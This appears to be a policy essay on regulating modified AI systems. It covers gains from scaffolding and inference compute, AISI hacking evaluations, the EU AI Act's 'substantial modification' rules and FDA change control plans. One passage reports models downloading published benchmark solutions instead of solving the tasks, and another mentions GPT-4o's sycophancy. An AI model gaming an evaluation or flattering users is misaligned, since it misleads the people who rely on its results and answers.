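In one case, a better method of checking solutions raised a mathematics score by 8 percentage points. Training with 200 times as much compute had raised it by 20 points. If the score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, the better checking method had the same effect as training with about 8 times as much compute (200^(8/20)).

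The table gives some of the estimates. The gains apply only to particular benchmarks.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computing cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
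| Fine-tuning the model to use a web browser | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With the agent in the table, the model might program as well as one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its training compute would still be below the threshold.

These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers rather than running their own experiments. A figure can also be high because extra training barely helps on a particular test. The method gave a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and repeated sampling, and the researchers considered some of their estimates implausible. The measure also fails for many agents, because if no model can complete a task without tools, no amount of training compute is equivalent to adding them.

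### Larger computing budgets

Newer studies keep the model the same and vary how much computing it can use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, limits the number of tokens a model can use on each attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports large gains from raising the limit. For hacking tasks, AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by the hours a skilled human would need.

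| Test | Change in token limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Hacking, most advanced models | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours |
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
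| Health questions | Beyond the usual limit | No further improvement |

The same research found that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. A test with a fixed budget can therefore understate both a model's capability and the progress from one generation to the next.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments in more detail. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one version of the test they learned whether each answer was correct. Few real users can give a model such reliable feedback, although a hacker usually knows whether an attack has worked. Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark where the researchers examined them, even without feedback.

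Researchers disagree about whether the gains from more computing time level off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, argues in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that returns diminish and performance eventually plateaus. AISI found no plateau in tests on two simulated computer networks. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

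The two findings conflict less than they seem to. AISI found a roughly constant gain each time the token budget was multiplied by the same factor, which means that each extra token helps less than the one before. Where the plateau begins probably depends on the task. MIRI's trend line averages scores from different benchmarks, so it may hide tasks on which models are still improving.

### Different scaffolding

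The evidence on scaffolding is less consistent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a software repair test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found much smaller differences. They ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds and repeated identical runs to measure how much the results varied by chance. On the hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of tasks, most differences between scaffolds were within 5 percentage points, but some were larger. One scaffold trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model and led another scaffold by 14 points with a different model.

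Part of the disagreement may come from poor connections between scaffolds and tests. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Their own experiment compared three competent products, all of which let the model run commands, so it does not show the effect of giving good tools to a model that had none.

Stronger models may also depend less on the choice of scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The later models' high scores leave less room for improvement, and their range combines two models, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

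These results are a reason for regulators not to treat every new scaffold as a new product. According to Liu and Han, popular coding scaffolds get more than two updates a day, and in one study, 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant improvement. Most reassessments would find no significant effect, but the occasional large one would be hard to predict from a description of the change.

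### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days. According to Anthropic, several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the company switched to Prove2Me, a platform that records how statements depend on each other and which still need a proof.

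The platform came from a research group at Columbia University, one of whose leaders now works at Anthropic. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia, attributes the earlier failures to the lack of such a system. The model appears to have been the same throughout. If so, it succeeded after those failures because of scaffolding from outside the company.

Two months later, Anthropic repeated the work with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the earlier run. They did not have Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. One agent led the other 999, and all used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

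This was not a clean test of scaffolding, because Anthropic had also changed the model and the number of agents, and had given the agents 47 proved results from the earlier project. The newer model also worked without the specialised platform, which suggests that some of what developers now build into scaffolding may later become part of the model.

The run used about 2 billion output tokens. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million, those would cost about $80,000, not counting input tokens. That is a lot for a hobbyist but very little compared with the cost of training an advanced model.

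### Where the model ends and the system begins

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues classify prompting, scaffolding, tools and sampling methods as changes to the system because they leave the underlying model the same, even though they can improve performance.

They treat a chatbot's memory the same way. If ChatGPT stores a fact about a user and includes it in later conversations, the model receives different input but has not changed. A model does change if its weights adjust as people use it. Two assistants could therefore learn the same habits from the same user, one through stored notes and the other through new weights, and only the second would contain a modified model.

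Adding tools to a model sometimes alters the model itself. Fine-tuning it to use a browser does, but connecting a browser to a model that can already use one alters only the system.

The distinction between changing a model and changing a system is especially weak for steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs. The study lists steering as a change to the system. Suppose one layer of a model computes Wx + b, where x is the layer's input and W and b are stored weights. A developer who steers the model by adding a fixed vector v gets Wx + b + v. Another developer could get exactly the same outputs by storing b + v in place of b, but that would count as a change to the model.

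A line based on weights is still useful because it is easy to check and matches how the AI Act assigns duties. But a company that connects someone else's model to hacking tools and runs 1,000 copies has used no training compute, so the one-third criterion would not make it a provider of the model. The Act's rules on high-risk systems might not apply either, since they cover only certain uses.

The EU's Code of Practice fills part of this gap for models with systemic risk, because its triggers for reassessment include new tools and more computing power during use. But the original provider must do the reassessment, and it may not know what its customers have built.

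One model can also underlie products with different risks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. An assessment of Fable with its safeguards on would reveal little about the risks of Mythos.

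### How much future scaffolding to assume

If better scaffolding does not trigger a new assessment, the original assessment has to account for later improvements. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model with the best improvements available and treating the result as a lower bound on its capabilities, since people may find better ones later. They also suggest that developers keep a safety buffer by adding protections before a model reaches the capability level they consider dangerous.

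Anthropic's 2023 policy included such a buffer. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time, and a warning threshold as met if the model passed at least half the tasks. The 10% rule makes sense if an attacker can try repeatedly, because 22 independent attempts at that rate would give about a 90% chance of at least one success.

Deciding how large the buffer should be is harder. In AISI's hacking tests, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million made time horizons six or seven times longer. A developer that tested only at the lower limit would need a buffer at least that large. Because newer models benefit more from extra computing, a buffer based on last year's models might be too small.

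Evaluators sometimes set a low token limit for practical reasons. AISI explains that without its 2.5-million-token cap, the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate their time horizons. Using the cap and a simple scaffold makes models comparable but understates what they can do. McFadyen and colleagues also used deliberately simple methods, so even with much larger token budgets, their results are a lower bound on what the models can do.

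AISI now tests models at several computing budgets and reports how performance changes. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not reached the model's limit. The institute is also trying to define the smallest budget that gives an informative result, and to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. This would save a lot of computing, since running its 71 hacking tasks five times each, at up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could take nearly 18 billion tokens.

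Predicting results at large token budgets from tests at smaller ones is risky, though, when success requires a minimum amount of work. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into one of its simulated networks. No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a series of tests below that budget would not have shown that any model could complete it.

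When Liu and Han first gave some models web access, those models downloaded the published solution in 71% of their attempts, so the researchers blocked the internet. Blocking it was right for measuring programming skill, but real users have internet access, so a safety evaluator may need to test both with and without it.

Testing one agent may also fail to predict how a team of agents behaves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless tendencies in individual agents can combine into failures in a group. An evaluator testing teams has to choose their size, roles and how they communicate, and there are far too many combinations to test them all.

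No assessment can cover everything that someone might build with a model later. It would be reasonable for the developer to state the largest computing budget, the tools and the number of agents that its assessment covers, much as a company must state the limits of a set of similar nanoforms. The developer would reassess the model if use beyond those limits became common. An open-weight model would need wider limits from the start, because the developer could not withdraw it.

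### Regulating companies instead of models

Some lawyers and policy researchers would avoid the question of what counts as a new model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposes regulating large AI developers as companies. Its sample law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one.

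They argue in part that training compute has become a worse proxy for capability. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at programming and mathematics because it reasoned before answering. It almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in California's SB 1047. They also ask why a system of dozens or hundreds of small models should be less dangerous than one large model just because each small one took less compute to train.

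In their view, a rule based directly on dangerous behaviour would not solve the problem. Experts still disagree about which behaviours are dangerous and how to measure them, and developers would have a reason not to look for behaviour that would bring them under the law.

They compare AI companies to banks, which regulators supervise as whole companies because a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank mismanages them. Regulators can assess medicines individually because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI systems seem closer to banking, since developers keep changing them and the risk depends partly on monitoring and security. Supervising the company would also cover risks that don't come from a particular model, such as the theft of secret training methods or sabotage by an employee.

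Under one version of the proposal, a large developer would report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in all its systems. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially raise capabilities or risk, whether it called the change a new model, an update or a new scaffold.

This would remove many arguments over names, but somebody would still have to decide which changes were substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measurement remains a problem, but they argue that regulators would be debating risk instead of the definition of a model.

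They also consider a compromise in which training at least one very large model brings a company under the rules, which then cover its activities more generally. California's SB 53 partly works this way, but its requirement to publish transparency reports still depends on whether a model is new or "substantially modified".

### Small firms and open weights

A company could try to stay below the $1 billion threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and employment law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at this level that such a split would be obvious. Their reply is fairly convincing for subsidiaries, but it doesn't address independent companies that build on one another's models.

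Those companies may not need much money. The $80,000 for output tokens in the second Fermat project is 1/12,500 of the proposed threshold. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers took three days to produce a computer-checked proof of a theorem about sums of three primes, using three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me. Better coordination can also reduce the cost. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a Cursor experiment in which an improved team of agents built database software of similar quality for a fraction of the earlier cost.

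Most small firms will use these methods for harmless work, and a rule covering all of these firms would have the same drawbacks as a broad rule on fine-tuning. When a firm uses a large developer's closed model, the developer can see the requests. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor inputs and outputs, restrict risky features and limit how often customers can use a model. A law aimed at large developers could require these measures. A customer running 1,000 agents should be fairly easy to notice, unless it spreads the work across many accounts or several developers' models.

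A developer that releases open weights loses that control. A regulator could still require a large developer to assess the model before release, but anyone with enough hardware could later add tools and run as many copies as they liked. The law might not reach a developer that was based abroad or spent less than $1 billion a year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the leading companies, and say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. Strict limits on possessing or using powerful models might then become necessary, but they would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks. This protection would help regardless of who built the AI system or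 whether its weights had changed.

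## Changes approved in advance: high-risk AI systems and medical software

The EU AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk AI system plan some changes in advance and make them later without a new assessment. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including hiring, education and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law requires an outside body to check, as with many medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness, data quality and human oversight.

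### The two parts of the definition

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Lawmakers kept this wording when they revised the Act in July 2026, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

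Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. It covers changes that the provider determined, along with their effect on performance, at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that learning here means adapting automatically, so a vendor that retrains its system by hand once a year may fall outside Article 43(4). That vendor can still rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23), which apply to every high-risk system.

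"Foreseen" is a looser standard than "pre-determined". But one sentence about periodic retraining in a provider's documentation would be weak grounds for claiming that a change was foreseen, because an assessment can hardly cover a change whose effects nobody considered. Schnurr (2026) argues in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, that a system that keeps learning must stay within the limits of its original risk assessment. The provider must also keep the system compliant, even when a change was planned.

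For most systems in Annex III, including hiring tools, the provider does the assessment itself, so it also approves its own list of planned changes. A regulator may see that list only if it investigates. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and products such as medical devices.

### A hiring tool, one change at a time

Suppose a vendor sells a retailer a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The tool's assessment allows yearly retraining on recent applications, as long as the error rates for men and women differ by no more than 3 percentage points. The table, which adapts and extends Schnurr's example, shows how the rules would probably apply to later changes.

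| Change | Who makes it | Substantial modification? | Provider afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with a gap of 2.5 points | Vendor | No | Vendor |
| Retraining, with a gap of 5 points | Vendor | Probably | Vendor |
| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off | Retailer | Not if the vendor assessed those settings | Usually the vendor |
| Newer base model | Vendor | Probably, unless the assessment covered it | Vendor |
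| Use for all the retailer's jobs | Retailer | Unclear | Vendor or retailer |
| Use for promotions, with staff records and video analysis | Retailer | Very likely | Retailer |

The vendor set the 3-point limit itself. Without it, the vendor would have to decide whether even a small shift in the error rates had "affected" compliance, and the Act gives no figure for how large a shift counts.

Changing the settings can change who gets an interview, even though the code and training data stay the same. A careful vendor would test the whole range of settings it offers and block any outside that range.

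Switching to a new base model is the hardest case. The vendor does no training, so there is no compute to count under the one-third rule, yet the tool may rank people quite differently. Schnurr's answer depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the switch. A vendor can foresee switching models without knowing how a model that doesn't exist yet will treat applicants. It could commit to tests that any replacement must pass, but it is uncertain whether this counts as planning the change. If the tests were as thorough as the first assessment, the exemption would spare the vendor little more than paperwork.

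Schnurr also finds it unclear whether a company changes a tool's purpose by extending it within one of the uses listed in Annex III, as the retailer does by ranking applicants for all its jobs. The wording of Article 3(12) suggests that it does, because it defines the intended purpose to include "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider has stated. An assessment of the tool for hiring shop assistants does not cover hiring regional managers. The vendor could have declared a broader purpose, but it would then have needed evidence for every kind of job, much as a company must justify the limits of a set of similar nanoforms.

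### How responsibility moves

The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways for another company to become the provider of a high-risk system. The company can put its own name on the system, make a substantial modification to it, or give an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The first provider then stops being the provider of "that specific AI system". In the example, the retailer would be responsible for its promotion tool, while the vendor would presumably still be responsible for the copies its other customers use.

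The vendor must help the retailer comply, but Schnurr complained in June 2026 that the Act did not specify how much. The July revision partly addresses this by listing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But Schnurr finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the vendor that it has changed the tool, so the vendor may not know that the retailer needs help.

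The first provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot could presumably include this restriction in its terms of use. A customer that built a hiring tool anyway would have all the duties of a provider but no right under this rule to the developer's documentation. Schnurr notes that the Act doesn't specify what form the restriction must take or whether the developer must also enforce it technically.

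A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model or component. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. A vendor that builds a hiring tool on a downloaded open-weight general-purpose model therefore appears to need an agreement with the model's developer, even though the developer may not know the vendor exists.

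### Later deadlines and older systems

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

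A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until it undergoes a "significant change to the design", after which the vendor must comply in full. If the vendor sells one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without assessing the tool.

This trigger differs from substantial modification and is harder to apply, because an exempt tool may have no initial assessment to compare with. It also has the awkward effect that a vendor could lose the exemption by redesigning an old tool to remove a bias, but would keep it by leaving the bias alone. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply.

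### CERRE's proposals and the missing guidelines

The European Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, listed in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but it does not seem to have published them by early December 2026. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) instead cover which systems are high-risk.

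Schnurr makes six recommendations for the guidance:

- Give companies workable criteria for when a change affects compliance, with examples on both sides of the line.
- Explain how far a purpose can expand before it counts as a new one.
- Address general-purpose and agentic systems, which have no assessed starting point.
- Separate testing and internal use from release.
- Specify what companies in the supply chain must tell each other.
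- Use terms consistently across EU product laws, and coordinate the authorities that enforce them.

Schnurr proposes sorting changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation that oversees it. This is a better starting point than a compute threshold because it covers changes that need no training, such as a new tool, a weaker filter or less human oversight. Schnurr suggests learning from medical device guidance, which already combines a flowchart with examples of significant and non-significant software changes.

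When a modified product needs a new assessment, the EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr recommends as a model, lets the company reuse earlier tests of anything the modification did not affect. For example, if the vendor's new base model changes the rankings but not how the tool keeps records, the vendor would not have to test the record-keeping again.

Schnurr wants routine updates generally to stay outside the regime so that companies do not delay improvements. But an update can look routine and still go wrong, as OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o did. As a possible safeguard, Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns about the extra work. The check seems worthwhile because small changes can add up here, as they can in general-purpose models.

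The recommendation on testing is more debatable. Developers often send a random share of users to a new version to compare it with the old one. The Act exempts research before release but not "testing in real world conditions", for which high-risk systems have a separate route that requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. Schnurr argues that strict limits on live testing could make products worse, while accepting that tests must not expose people to harm. For a hiring tool the strict rules are easy to defend, because an applicant whom a test version rejects may really lose the job. (CERRE's series had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although the paper presents its views as the author's own.)

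### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews planned changes itself. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application.

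A plan has three parts. For software that looks for bleeding on brain scans, they might contain the following:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model so that it also works with a second make of scanner |
| Modification protocol | Which scans to collect, how to retrain, which tests the new version must pass, and how to release it and inform hospitals |
| Impact assessment | The risks and benefits of each change, alone and together with the others, and how the tests control the risks |

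The manufacturer retrains the model and runs the tests. If the new version fails, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

The changes must be specific enough for the manufacturer to test, so a promise to improve the algorithm is not enough. A plan also cannot give the device a new intended use. If the software was meant to move urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list, the manufacturer could not use the plan to turn it into a tool that diagnoses patients without a radiologist. The device must remain safe and effective. If the FDA cleared it as substantially equivalent to an older device, it must also remain substantially equivalent to that device.

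Manufacturers in the US often obtain clearance for a new device by comparing it with one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the law allows comparison only with the version the FDA reviewed, not with versions produced later under the plan. This prevents one kind of gradual drift, in which planned updates to one manufacturer's device become the starting point for another's product.

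A version that falls short of the plan's standard can still pass its test by luck, especially if the manufacturer can try repeatedly. Suppose the software must detect at least 90% of bleeds in a test with 400 positive scans, and a retrained version's true detection rate is 88.5%. It would pass roughly one time in five. If the manufacturer trained ten versions with that same rate and tested each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one would pass is nearly 90%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a larger margin after each failure.

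The FDA's public records show which devices have an authorised plan, but not how often manufacturers have used one. A manufacturer that makes a planned change normally documents it in its own quality records instead of applying to the agency. The number of authorised plans therefore indicates interest in the approach, but provides little evidence of how well the updated devices perform.

### When one planned update affects other systems

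Both approaches assess one product at a time. Schnurr describes a hospital where system A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to recommend anaesthetic doses, and system C uses it to set how readily an alarm is raised on the ward. System D then uses C's output to help allocate beds.

Suppose the maker of A releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients and moves some of them from the high-risk group to the low-risk group. Nobody has modified C, but it now raises an alarm for these patients only after a larger change in their vital signs. C's maker may have tuned the alarm limits to the old groups, so C could perform worse even though A has become more accurate.

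A's plan could require its maker to warn hospitals whenever the distribution of scores changes, and the makers of B and C could state which versions of A they have tested. The hospital would still have to check the combination, since it may be the only party that knows all four systems are connected.

### Models without a fixed purpose

The FDA can judge an update to brain-scan software because it knows what the software is for. A general-purpose model has no specific intended use, and Schnurr points out that products built on one usually have no initial assessment to compare a change against.

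Even the purpose of a deployment can be unclear. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general assistant for all its staff. Employees in the hiring department use it to summarise CVs, and some start asking it to compare candidates. At some point the company has arguably given the assistant a high-risk purpose, though no manager decided to. If the law set a low threshold for this, many ordinary employers would become providers. An agent that can plan and use tools might enter a high-risk area on its own while pursuing a broader task. Schnurr considers the Act's test poorly suited to that case.

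There is also a technical objection. If Pacchiardi and colleagues are right that nobody can yet limit in advance how much fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, a developer cannot honestly promise that a planned fine-tune will have only a small effect.

Under a medical change control plan, the manufacturer commits in advance to a test and to withholding any version that fails it, so it does not have to predict what retraining will do. A developer of general-purpose models could likewise publish the kinds of training it intends to do, its limits for hacking ability, refusals and other risks, and what it will do if a version exceeds them. The EU's Code of Practice already takes a step towards this by requiring developers to state what would undermine their safety case.

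The reply works only for harms that somebody has thought to test for. Missed bleeds are easy to define and count, but GPT-4o's sycophancy and emergent misalignment were much harder to anticipate. A plan for a general-purpose model would need open-ended testing as well as fixed limits, and the developer would have to be able to withdraw a version that passed the tests but still caused harm.

Approving changes in advance is most promising for fine-tuning that customers do through a developer's own service. The developer could specify the permitted methods and kinds of data, test every customer's version automatically before it goes into use, and switch off any that cause trouble. The developer could not enforce an approved plan on people who download open weights.
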